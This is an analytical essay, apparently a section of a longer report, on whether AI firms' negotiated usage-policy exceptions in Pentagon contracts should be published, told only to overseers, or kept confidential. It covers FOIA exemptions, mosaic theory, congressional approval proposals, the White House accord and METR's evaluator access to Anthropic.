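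Another participant in the Palantir discussion argued that nobody should read a usage policy as a commitment. On this view, Anthropic could start allowing weapons work tomorrow without breaking a promise. This argument has some merit, since companies often revise their policies and Anthropic's includes a clause that lets the company make exceptions. Anyone who reads that clause knows that some customers may have different terms.

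The reply is weaker when a company uses its policy to reassure people about a particular customer, as Google did when it pointed critics of Project Nimbus to its ordinary terms. A company that gives that reassurance should at least mention any exception that makes it untrue, whether or not consumer protection law on misleading statements requires it to.

Publishing exceptions might also help a company keep to its own limits. In a later discussion, a commenter argued that a power to grant secret exceptions invites officials to demand more of them in classified settings, where a company is less able to push back. The events of 2026 give this mixed support. OpenAI obtained better wording from the Department of Defense after a public outcry, but Anthropic defended its limits in public and lost the customer. Publicity makes it more embarrassing for a company to give way, but it doesn't reduce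 the business the company could lose by refusing.

### Private contracts as a source of public rules

The argument from legitimacy is about who should decide what governments may do with AI. Tillipman calls the current American approach "regulation by contract". She objects that these contracts lack the public deliberation and durability of a statute, and that they bind only the parties who sign them. If OpenAI's contract bars a certain kind of surveillance, the Department can still carry it out with another supplier's model, so a unit's limits could depend on whose software it has.

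Laperruque (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*. He works on surveillance at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington advocacy group, but wrote the piece in a personal capacity. He thinks questions this important need open debate and shouldn't be left to "opaque contract provisions" between technology companies and the government. EFF adds that the public should not have to rely on a few chief executives or Pentagon officials to protect its civil liberties.

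But these critics want different things. *All Lawful Use* (2026), an anonymous guest post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, urges employees, journalists and lawmakers to ask first for the full contract. Laperruque calls the details of the agreement "an essential starting point". EFF asks for both transparency and enforceable legal limits, and says secret agreements are no substitute for them.

Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to settle these matters, and publishing the contracts would not address most of her objections. The parties could still amend a published contract. Under a standard federal contract, a company that disputes the government's actions must usually keep working and claim money afterwards, and an Other Transaction agreement does not have to include even that remedy. The right to end the contract may also give a company little protection in practice. Tillipman cites a Washington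 Post report that, if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

Tillipman is right that a law would do more. If Congress barred the military from running AI over bulk data about Americans, no contract could permit it, and people would know that without seeing the contract. But legislators would write a better law if they knew what the contracts already allow, and Tillipman says that any analysis of OpenAI's deal is incomplete without the full text. Publication is also a smaller demand, and a company can meet it without waiting for Congress.

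### What critics found in OpenAI's amended clause

Outsiders can check a company's claims against its contracts only if they can learn something from the contract language. OpenAI's March amendment is a good test of this because several critics read it closely.

The first of its two sentences bans intentional domestic surveillance. It opens with "Consistent with applicable laws" and names three of those laws: the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches; the National Security Act of 1947; and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978.

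The opening phrase could mean that the Department will obey both the law and the ban. Tillipman's reading leaves interpretation to the Department, in which case the ban may add nothing to what the law already forbids.

Those laws have allowed large-scale surveillance. Laperruque notes that the government collected Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade under one provision of FISA. It also ran programmes that collected data on millions of people under Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on intelligence gathering. OpenAI's original clause cited that order by name. The amended sentence omits it but introduces its list of laws with "including", so the order may still be covered.

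The worry about the word "intentionally" comes from how US agencies already collect data. According to *All Lawful Use*, they generally may not seek out Americans' data in bulk, but may keep what they obtain incidentally while looking for something else. Laperruque cites US Special Operations Command's purchase of location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of them were American, the military obtained location data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without intending to surveil any of them.

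The second sentence bars "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including through the "procurement or use" of purchased data. Laperruque finds this encouraging but points out that the government has long used "surveillance" to mean only collecting data, not searching it afterwards. The laws named in the contract generally don't define "tracking" or "monitoring".

Suppose the military has bought a set of phone locations and asks the model to map how people, many of them American, travel through a stretch of the US border. A critic would call this deliberate tracking through the use of purchased data, which the clause bars. A government lawyer could answer that the surveillance ended when the military bought the data, and that the military is now studying traffic, not any particular American. The critic seems to have the better argument, because the word "use" would add very little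 if the clause covered only collection. But the lawyer's reading isn't absurd, and a definition elsewhere in the contract could support it.

If OpenAI had published only the category, by stating that the contract prohibits domestic surveillance of Americans, the summary would have been defensible, but critics could not have found any of these gaps. EFF mentions a similar case from the Anthropic talks, in which the Department reportedly agreed to respect the company's limits only "as appropriate". A short summary could have reported that as an agreement to both limits.

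Critics could also compare the contract's text with OpenAI's account of it. OpenAI said the deal could not enable mass surveillance of Americans, but *All Lawful Use* found nothing in the original excerpts to stop the Department from analysing data it had bought. The post also disputed OpenAI's claim that supplying its models only through the cloud rules out fully autonomous weapons. A model running in a data centre could steer a drone remotely, as a person can.

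Critics learned a good deal from a few published lines, but they could not establish which reading of the clause is correct, partly because OpenAI had released only excerpts.

### What a published contract leaves out

Sceptics can accept all this and still doubt that publication achieves much. A contract doesn't show how the customer uses the model, whether the company has changed the safeguards, or how the government interprets the law. Laperruque's five questions about the OpenAI deal are a fair measure of this limitation, because he wrote them after reading the amended terms.

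- What counts as the "mass domestic surveillance" that OpenAI rules out, and which forms of it does the company think are legal? The full contract might contain a definition, but OpenAI would have to explain its view of the law separately.
- Do "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave the military free to gather Americans' data incidentally? A definition could settle this.
- Does the ban cover searching and analysing data, or only collecting it? Here too a sentence in the contract could be enough.
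- How will OpenAI treat surveillance that rests on legal reasoning which neither the public nor a court has reviewed? No contract could answer this fully. Laperruque notes that the executive branch has never published its reasons for thinking that buying data complies with the Fourth Amendment, although the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that electronic location tracking required a warrant.
- How will the exclusion of intelligence agencies work, and will it last? The contract could show whether the exclusion is binding. It would not reveal whether an agency had asked another part of the Department to run a task on its behalf.

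The full text could therefore answer some of these questions and partly answer others, but it would do less to settle doubts about technical safeguards. *All Lawful Use* argues that OpenAI's limits could hold only if the company was free to build safeguards that block some lawful uses. A clause granting that freedom would be well worth seeing, but it wouldn't show what OpenAI's filters blocked.

Supporters of publication reply that accountability requires the text of an exception, even though the text alone isn't enough. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes transparency in general this way, as a foundation for accountability that often needs separate verification. The reasoning holds for exceptions, because if someone leaked records of the military's searches, a reader would need the contract to tell whether those searches broke it.

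But "necessary" is a slight overstatement. An inspector with access to both the contract and the records could compare them without publishing either, so publication is necessary only if the public does the checking. Accepting the reply also means accepting that a published contract can reassure people more than it should if the company has separately loosened the safeguards. Publishing the contract would work better alongside a statement of whether the customer's safeguards differ from everyone else's.

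### How much companies disclose about enforcement

Knowing the exceptions is also of limited use if a company doesn't enforce its policy against everyone else. Klyman studied the policies of 30 developers in 2024 and found 127 distinct restrictions, but very little information about how they were enforced. Developers decided for themselves what was acceptable. Some could hardly enforce their rules, because anyone could download the model and run it privately.

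Only seven of the 30 policies explicitly prohibited weapons-related content, and only seven prohibited surveillance. A duty to publish exceptions would have required little disclosure from the other developers in those areas, because a company doesn't need to make an exception for a use it doesn't forbid.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. All 13 published the uses they prohibit. The companies met an average of 69% of the indicators on usage policies and their enforcement, with Anthropic meeting 100%, OpenAI 60% and Meta 40%. They met an average of only 25% of the indicators on data about how people use the models.

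Wan and colleagues also found that OpenAI had become less open about enforcement. In 2024 it said that it used human reviewers and automated classifiers, and that it warned, suspended or banned users who broke the rules. It gave much less detail in the equivalent 2025 document for its o3 model, where it said, for example, that the model can refuse to create an image if a request may violate policy.

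In April 2026, Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* reviewed 13 organisations and found that the leading ones had made moderate progress on reporting incidents and policy violations, and the rest limited progress. Providers did report child sexual abuse material. Anthropic, for instance, disclosed that it had reported 5,005 pieces of content to the US clearinghouse for such material in the second half of 2025. But the prevalence of other misuse remained unknown. A comparable count for surveillance or weapons work would be more relevant here, though harder to produce, since investigators can't match a lawful-looking intelligence query against a database of known images, as they can with abuse material.

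Companies are also reluctant to say how many customers get special treatment. Only Amazon and IBM disclosed whether anyone had specialised access to their models, and they gave rough numbers for each type of user. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which sets out the company's answers for the index, Anthropic confirmed that it gave select customers early access but said it couldn't provide exact statistics. It also questioned what anyone could learn from the number of such customers about how responsible it was.

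Early access is not an exception to a usage policy, and Anthropic's question about a bare count is reasonable. A count of customers allowed to do what the policy forbids would be more informative. The index has indicators for a company's five largest government contracts and for regional differences in its policy, but none for terms negotiated with particular customers. Anthropic could therefore receive full marks for its usage policy without publishing the text of any exception.

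## The case for keeping exceptions confidential

The Department of Defense and its AI suppliers have defended their agreements at length but have said very little about why the public can't read them. There is a stronger case for confidentiality than the one they have made. It is based on what adversaries and competitors could learn from the terms, and on a view about who should set limits for the military.

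### The reasons the parties have given

Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security work, at first promised a "clear and more comprehensive explanation" of the February deal. According to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, she later told a user on X, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you." She gave no reason in that reply for keeping the language confidential. A company spokesperson answered the outlet's questions with links to Altman's earlier statements, and the Department didn't respond. In its post, OpenAI quotes what it calls "the relevant language" but doesn't explain why the rest is private.

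In a public statement that appeared in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), Google said it was proud to support national security and listed work such as translation and fleet maintenance, but it did not describe the deal's terms. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the full details of the contract are classified. If that is right, Google couldn't lawfully publish them. In September, Google, xAI and Anthropic did not answer The Intercept's questions about their contracts.

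The Department has mostly given its reasons for confidentiality when withholding or deleting records. It cited military secrecy and corporate confidentiality when it redacted the documents The Intercept had sued for. In another case, it deleted public records of roughly $200 million in AI surveillance contracts, most of it for Project Maven, a military programme that uses AI to analyse drone and satellite images. Poulson reports in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* that a defence official justified the deletion by citing national security exceptions in the federal procurement rules.

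None of these statements explains how disclosing, say, a limit on surveillance would help an enemy. The more detailed arguments come from secrecy law and the judges who have applied it.

### What an adversary could learn

Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act covers national security. It applies to records that an executive order authorises the government to keep secret and that are "in fact properly classified", according to a Department of Justice brief to the Supreme Court. The order is Executive Order 13526, from 2009. The information it covers includes military plans, intelligence methods and the capabilities of systems, according to a government information sheet posted by U.S. Right to Know (2023), a campaign group. The official who classifies something must also be able to describe the damage that disclosure could do.

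A contract term could reveal a capability. If an exception let a naval command use a model to find submarines by combining satellite images with sonar recordings, a foreign navy that read it would learn that the command has such a tool or expects to have one soon. An amendment could also reveal a plan, for example if a command suddenly added a language and a dozen company engineers to its agreement.

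Published terms could also reveal what a tool will refuse to process. If a militant group knew that a filter stopped an agency's model from processing text about growing pathogens, it could paste a page of such text into its messages. The model might then decline to summarise them, and an analyst would have to read them instead. This is probably the best security argument specific to AI, because an adversary can trigger a refusal on purpose.

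Military practice offers some support for secrecy. Armed forces usually classify their detailed rules of engagement, which tell soldiers when they may fire, because an enemy who knew the rules could exploit them. An enemy might exploit a negotiated limit on targeting in the same way.

Secrecy also prolongs a military advantage. Warren (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Department's research chief, as saying the May agreements would help military personnel "maintain an unfair advantage and achieve absolute decision superiority". Michael was describing the purpose of the deals, not defending secrecy, but anyone who shares his aim has a reason to hide how the tools work.

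But an adversary would learn very little from many of the known limits. OpenAI's published clauses rely mostly on statutes and on Directive 3000.09, all of which foreign governments can already read. The contract's ban on deliberately tracking Americans might lead a foreign spy service to work through American intermediaries, but it could have got the same idea from the surveillance laws, which have given Americans extra protection for decades.

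### The mosaic argument

According to the mosaic argument, details that are harmless separately can become harmful when combined. A list of an agency's suppliers, the dates of their contracts, and the places where their engineers travel might each reveal nothing important. But a patient analyst with all three might work out which command is preparing for what.

US courts have often accepted this. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), Vietnam War protesters sued, claiming that the National Security Agency had intercepted their messages. The federal appeals court in Washington compared modern intelligence gathering to constructing a mosaic, and allowed the government to decline to say whether it had intercepted anything.

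The Supreme Court adopted similar reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). The requesters wanted to know which universities and researchers had worked on MKULTRA, a CIA programme of experiments on controlling human behaviour. The Court let the agency withhold the researchers' names. It also let the agency withhold some institutions' names, because a knowledgeable observer could often deduce from a project's location who had run it. The decision depended on a statute that protects intelligence sources, so it doesn't automatically cover an ordinary defence supplier.

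After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Justice Department refused to name hundreds of people it had detained. In *Center for National Security Studies v. Department of Justice* (2003), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., accepted by two votes to one that a full list could help terrorists map the investigation. Judge David Tatel dissented, arguing that the majority had deferred uncritically to the government's poorly explained claim.

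Legal scholar David Pozen developed this complaint in a 2005 Yale Law Journal article on the mosaic theory. He accepted that adversaries do combine pieces of information, but worried that the government could use the theory to withhold almost anything, since nobody can prove that a given detail would never help an adversary when combined with others.

The worry is justified, but Executive Order 13526 partly addresses it. The order lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts only if the combination reveals an additional connection that meets the standard for classification. An official who wants to hide the name of an AI supplier on mosaic grounds should therefore be able to explain, at least to a judge in private, what the name would reveal when combined with other facts.

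### Which disclosures would cause the harm

The security argument doesn't apply equally to all five levels of disclosure.

| Feared harm | Disclosure that could cause it | Disclosure that usually would not |
|---|---|---|
| An adversary learns of a capability | A narrow category of use, especially with the customer's name | Existence; a broad category such as foreign intelligence analysis |
| An adversary infers a plan | Use in practice; dated changes to a named unit's terms | Existence; broad category; standing limits |
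| An adversary triggers refusals | Text describing what the filters block | Existence; broad category; limits that repeat public law |
| An adversary completes a mosaic | Several levels together, particularly customer and use in practice | Existence alone; a broad category covering many agencies |

The most dangerous kind of disclosure is how an exception is used in practice, and almost nobody asks for the military to publish its live queries. Disclosing only that an exception exists is usually the safest, but *FOIA Exemptions*, an older government guide, notes that courts have upheld refusals to say whether requested records exist.

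An agency could use the rule the guide describes if admitting to any contract with an AI company would expose a secret programme. The Department can't give that reason for the eight agreements of May 2026, because it announced them itself.

The text is the hardest level to judge, because one contract can contain both sensitive material and material that is safe to publish. A clause that bars domestic surveillance could be public while an annex describing the filters stays secret, much as governments attach classified annexes to public notices of arms sales. OpenAI has already published clauses from an agreement that covers classified networks, so the parties who allowed this evidently judged that a contract for secret work can contain limits that are safe to publish.

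### Prices, methods and bargaining positions

Companies have a separate interest in confidentiality. A competitor who reads a supplier's contract might learn what the supplier charges, how it adapts its models and how much it will concede in negotiations. Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act protects some of this information. According to a Department of Justice guide, the exemption covers trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that is privileged or confidential and was "obtained from a person", a term that includes companies.

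The leading case on what "confidential" means began when Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop took in food stamps every year. The agency released the shops' names and addresses but withheld the sales figures. Witnesses testified that retailers use estimates of rivals' sales to choose locations and plan strategy, and that the real figures would be a windfall for competitors. Lower courts ordered the release anyway, because the agency hadn't shown that the competitive harm would be "substantial".

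The Supreme Court reversed the lower courts in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Gorsuch (2019) wrote for the majority that the statute doesn't mention substantial competitive harm. Under the statute, information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether the assurance is always necessary. The Justice Department later told agencies that it currently isn't, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Issues FOIA Exemption 4 Guidance Following Argus Leader*.

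Gorsuch also argued for protecting business information on the practical ground that companies may cooperate more readily with the government if they trust it to keep their secrets. This argument has some force for AI, because the 2025 agreements commit the companies to brief the Department on how their models perform and to forecast risks. A company would probably be less candid about a model's flaws if its rivals could request the briefing.

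The argument is weaker for the terms of an exception, partly because Exemption 4 covers only information "obtained from a person". In *Detention Watch Network et al v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*, Schofield (2016) considered whether the government could withhold the daily price per bed in its contracts for private immigration detention. The government argued that competitors could "reverse-engineer the contractor's pricing strategies" and underbid the contractor. She held that a bid comes from the company, but the final terms also require the government's agreement, so Exemption 4 didn't cover the prices in the signed contracts.

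On that reasoning, a clause permitting an agency to analyse intercepted messages isn't confidential business information either. Schofield also ruled that the prices in her case weren't confidential, but she used the competitive-harm test that the Supreme Court has since rejected, so only the first part of her reasoning is still useful. She sits on a trial court in New York, and her ruling doesn't bind other courts. In 2004 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. stopped the Air Force from releasing some of the prices in a contract with McDonnell Douglas.

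Congress has also limited the exemptions. Since 2016, an agency has generally had to foresee actual harm to an interest the exemption protects in order to withhold information, as FOIA Wiki's *Foreseeable Harm Standard* explains. Argus Leader made its request before that change. To withhold an AI contract today, an agency may therefore need to identify a harm, even if the information counts as confidential.

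Other Transaction agreements get extra protection through Exemption 3, which covers information that another statute specifically protects. The relevant statute, the U.S. Code's *Research projects* section, protects what a company submits while seeking such an agreement. For five years after the Department receives them, nobody can use the Freedom of Information Act to compel release of three kinds of material:

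- proposals and their supporting documents;
- business plans submitted in confidence;
- technical information submitted in confidence.

The list doesn't include the agreement that the parties sign. If OpenAI had proposed a limit on surveillance in its bid, the statute would probably protect the proposal but not the resulting contract clause. The statute also doesn't clearly protect a draft that the Department wrote and sent to the company. OpenAI described the document containing the phrase "minimal refusal rates" as such a draft. The Department relied on the provision only eight times in the year to September 2025, according to the Department of War's *Freedom of Information Act Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*.

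A company's bargaining position is the most plausible commercial secret in an exception. If every customer could see the widest permission a company had granted, other governments might demand the same. The Department has its own interest in secrecy, since it can negotiate with each supplier separately while knowing everyone's terms. Warren cites a New York Times report that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its reservations.

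OpenAI said it had asked the Department to offer the same terms to all AI companies. A company that wants its competitors to have its terms can't easily claim that those terms are a commercial secret. It could still reasonably withhold prices and technical methods, which few people who want to read an exception need.

### Who should decide what the military may do

Some people oppose publishing exceptions because the public might use the information to campaign against the supplier. They argue that elected governments should decide which lawful uses of AI the military needs, and that neither suppliers nor campaigners should be able to overrule them.

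A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post relays a report that Google's contract gives the company no power to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", though Reuters hadn't confirmed this. The reported clause concerns Google's power over military decisions and doesn't give a reason for keeping the contract secret.

The argument for secrecy also rests on the claim that, if the terms are public, critics can punish a company for accepting them until it asks for different ones. OpenAI's March amendment came during a boycott by users, many of whom may not have been American voters. Supporters of publication count this as a success, but someone who thinks that only voters and their representatives should set military limits could see it as an indirect private veto.

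Some critics of the AI companies distrust both these deals and corporate limits on the state. Heidy Khlaaf wasn't defending confidentiality, but she told The Intercept she was worried that private corporations had the power to make "determinations in warfare that are ultimately state obligations", including decisions about guardrails.

Public pressure doesn't always work, which weakens the concern that disclosure would give critics a veto. In 2018 Google chose not to renew its Project Maven contract after staff protested. When employees objected to another military deal in 2026, Google kept it. Fortune (2026) reported that the company told staff it "proudly" works with the military and would continue to do so.

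The argument also equates the right to decide with a right to decide in private. The Department could publish an any-lawful-use clause, hear the complaints and still refuse to change it. Congress is also part of elected government, and legislators would need to know the terms to write good rules on military AI. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported in April that Congress was far from passing any. The government's authority is a good reason to deny suppliers a veto over lawful operations, but a much weaker reason to hide the terms from voters.

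### How much the government keeps secret unnecessarily

All these arguments assume that officials withhold roughly the right things. People who have worked with classified information often doubt this.

- Rodney McDaniel, executive secretary of the National Security Council under President Reagan, estimated that only 10% of classification protected legitimate secrets. A congressionally created commission on government secrecy quoted him in its 1997 report.
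- Carol Haave, a senior Defense Department security official, told a House subcommittee in 2004 that perhaps half of classification was excessive.
- Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the 11 September attacks, said that three-quarters of the classified material he read shouldn't have been classified.

These are impressions. None of the three drew a random sample, and Kean had read mostly about terrorism. The figures are also not estimates of how often officials wrongly withhold contract terms. It is still striking that experienced insiders, one of them responsible for security at the Department, put the share so high.

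Executive Order 13526 forbids officials from classifying information to prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. Officials could plausibly be tempted to do either with an AI contract. In 1971, Erwin Griswold argued before the Supreme Court for the government's effort to suppress the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1989 he wrote that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from their publication, and that officials who classify documents worry mostly about embarrassment.

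The Department's record on AI also gives some reason for doubt. In September 2024 a federal judge found that it hadn't adequately explained why it was withholding from a journalist 5,000 pages about its use of AI, according to Law360's *DOD Must Explain FOIA Exemption In AI Usage Case, Judge Says* (2024). The Department had relied on an exemption for critical infrastructure. The judge didn't order release, so the Department may have had a good reason that it didn't give.

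Defenders of secrecy can reply that outsiders can't judge what should be withheld. Someone who hasn't read a redacted page doesn't know what it would reveal, and a high rate of overclassification wouldn't show that any particular page was safe to release. This is a good argument against publishing everything at once, but it doesn't show that the secrecy is justified, because outsiders can't confirm that either. The Freedom of Information Act addresses this problem by requiring the agency to justify withholding records and allowing a judge to read them in private, though judges usually defer to the government on national security.

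Outsiders can sometimes notice when a redaction covers too much. The redacted "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February amendment may be an example, since OpenAI had already described its main safeguards publicly. If the section describes the same safeguards, the government could probably release at least the sentences that repeat what is public and withhold details of what the classifiers block.

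## The case for telling overseers and not the public

Some people would have an overseer read the full terms of negotiated exceptions in confidence and check them on the public's behalf. Everyone else would get a summary or an assurance. Judges handle withheld records in much the same way in freedom of information cases.

Telling only overseers would meet most of the security worries, since no adversary would learn what a filter blocks. It could also be a better check than publication in one respect, because an overseer could compare the contract with the model's safeguards and records of use, while the public would see only the contract. For example, critics of OpenAI's ban on deliberately tracking Americans could only argue about whether it covers searches of location data that the military has already bought. An overseer could look up how the contract defines tracking, then find out whether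 anyone had run such a search.

How much the public gains depends on what the overseer may report. If the overseer says only that it has reviewed the agreements and has no concerns, readers learn almost nothing. It could instead report, for example, that five of the eight agreements bar domestic surveillance and three don't. That would be much more informative, and it is hard to see how it would help an enemy.

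| Overseer | Who appoints it | What it may see | What it may publish | What it can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee of Congress | The House or Senate, mostly following party leaders' choices | What the Department hands over or the committee subpoenas, including classified text | Reports and hearings, without classified material | Hold hearings, propose laws, press for funding cuts |
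| Inspector general | For the Department of Defense, the President with the Senate's consent | The Department's records, including those on classified use | Reports, without classified material | Recommend changes, refer suspected crimes to prosecutors |
| Outside auditor | Usually the company | What the company agrees to show | Findings, subject to agreed redactions | Tell the board and, if its terms allow, the public |
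| Board committee | The company's board | Company records, though classified ones require clearance | Usually only what the company chooses to release | Press management or the full board to suspend service |
| Cleared staff | The company, once the government clears them | The classified work they are assigned to | Very little without permission | Raise it internally, tighten safeguards if the company allows |

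### Congress and inspectors general

A committee of Congress has the strongest remedy because it can draft legislation if it objects to an exception. When a contract permits every lawful use, only a change in the law can narrow those uses. Congress already receives confidential information about export licences, so there is precedent for telling a committee about exceptions in confidence.

But a committee has to decide to seek the documents, and a single member can't compel the Department to produce them. Warren sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, which oversees the Department, and she still had to ask for the contract language by letter.

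The Department's inspector general is better able than Anthropic to find out how the military uses a model, because the inspector general has a legal right to the Department's records and can subpoena documents from contractors. The Secretary can block an inquiry on certain national security grounds, but must then give Congress the reasons.

Inspectors general have limited job security. President Trump dismissed the Department's inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others. Inspectors general also judge conduct mainly by the law and the agency's own rules and contracts. If a contract allows any lawful use, an inspector could truthfully report that a search was legal and permitted by the contract, and the public still wouldn't know that the company forbids the same search to everyone else.

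### Asking Congress before deployment

These bodies would normally read a contract after the parties had signed it. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) proposes that Congress approve the riskiest government uses of AI before they begin. LawAI models this loosely on the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. It argues that if a few AI systems could do nearly all of a department's work, their design would matter at least as much as who runs the department.

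The process would work as follows:

1. Congress designates certain areas of government work as "Protected Use Cases". LawAI suggests criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments.
2. A statute bans AI in those areas by default. It exempts testing and development, and perhaps narrow AI systems that are unlikely to displace many civil servants.
3. The President sends Congress a proposal for a particular system. It describes the technology, its guardrails and test results, who may use it and for what, and which later modifications the agency could make.
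4. Congress negotiates changes. It could add an expiry date or reporting duties, or provide that breaking a safeguard voids the approval.
5. Congress authorises the deployment through ordinary legislation. The ban still applies to every other system.

Officials who wilfully broke the ban and vendors who wilfully helped them would face civil and criminal penalties. Vendors would therefore have their own reason to ask what customers were doing with their models.

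LawAI gives the example of a system that combines purchased data, security camera footage, mortgage applications and other lawfully collected records to look for crimes. It would probably find thousands. A malicious government could also point it at political opponents and ignore its allies, and the opponents would have trouble proving in court that they had been prosecuted for their politics. Under the proposal, an agency could build and test this system but not use it until Congress had passed a law.

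One objection is that Congress is gridlocked and knows little about AI. LawAI calls these concerns reasonable and proposes a congressional AI office, with separate majority and minority staffs and secure computers for classified proposals. It also notes that early Congresses controlled military spending down to soldiers' daily rations. Because the default is a ban, gridlock would block a deployment rather than let it proceed without oversight. People who fear abuse will like this, but a useful tool for investigating fraud could wait years for a vote.

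The proposal only partly overlaps with the problem of negotiated exceptions. It would govern what agencies do whether or not a company's usage policy forbids it. LawAI's suggested areas are domestic, so a contract for choosing targets abroad would fall outside them unless Congress added it. The proposal is also less confidential than the other arrangements here, because Congress normally publishes the laws it passes and the public could read at least the outline of each approval.

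### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the Trump administration's name for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page document describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

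- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports.

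The accord created no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the signatories agreed to, drawing on a White House statement. By 31 December, each company must form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it must set minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

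As Mascellino describes it, the accord does not address whether auditors would see customer-specific terms. None of the four layers mentions customer contracts or usage policies, and neither do the December commitments. An auditor who checks controls during deployment might ask why one customer's model has fewer of them, and could then learn of a loosened filter. The auditor probably wouldn't learn of a contract clause that permits an otherwise forbidden use, because the clause isn't a control on the model. A company could also limit the audit to its standard products and still meet the deadline for hiring an auditor.

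Desai (2026) also notes in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter standards, but the criticism looks right.

The government is also unlikely to press for the contracts to be included. Emil Michael, the Department of Defense's research chief, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the dates with the companies. Four of the six signatories are among the suppliers his department named in May.

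### What one outside evaluator has been able to see

*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced in October that researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, were getting much the same access as Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's reasoning sums up the case for telling overseers and not the public. The company wants to be publicly accountable, but some of the relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it shows that information to evaluators, who publish their conclusions.

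*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and legally privileged material. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

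The category for customer data could matter a great deal for negotiated exceptions. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and others, asks companies to give evaluators the same access as their own highly privileged employees, but it too excludes customers' sensitive data. An evaluator could argue that a contract term is the company's promise and not the customer's data. But a company that didn't want to show the contract could still cite the exclusion, even under conditions written by people who want strong outside evaluation.

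METR has mostly studied risks from the models themselves, and its record there is fairly encouraging. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report arguing that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research, and published its view that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion.

A later case is closer to what an overseer of contracts would do. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read both versions and calculated from one of the private indicators that the factor was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low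 but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. An overseer who had read an exception could similarly tell the public that the company's summary of it was too reassuring.

However, in the research assessment that METR published the same day, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states this at the top, along with Anthropic's explanation that the information could help other AI developers. Readers could learn METR's conclusions but couldn't check the reasoning, because Anthropic had withheld much of the evidence.

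### Boards, employees and OpenAI's own checks

A board committee can do more about a troubling exception than an outside auditor, because the board can order managers to renegotiate or stop supplying the customer. But directors have a duty to the company, which earns money from the contract. They may also hear only what managers pass on, which is why the AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to have prompt and unfiltered communication with boards.

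Employees could also serve as overseers. In an online debate about OpenAI's February agreement, a defender of the deal argued that critics were focusing too much on "legalese" and that a shared understanding with the Department mattered more. A commenter replied that a contract is most useful when the shared understanding breaks down. The commenter thought it was more important for an external party, or at least a large number of employees, to read the full contract than for outsiders to quibble over excerpts. OpenAI's leaders had already been mistaken about the contract a few times, the commenter said, and contracts often contain one clause that weakens another.

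Having many employees review the contract would help, because a company can choose one sympathetic reviewer but would have more trouble finding 200 employees who would all keep quiet about a clause that contradicted its public statements. These employees would still have salaries and often shares at stake, and most aren't procurement lawyers. The Department would also have to let them read the contract, and could reasonably object that every additional reader makes a leak more likely.

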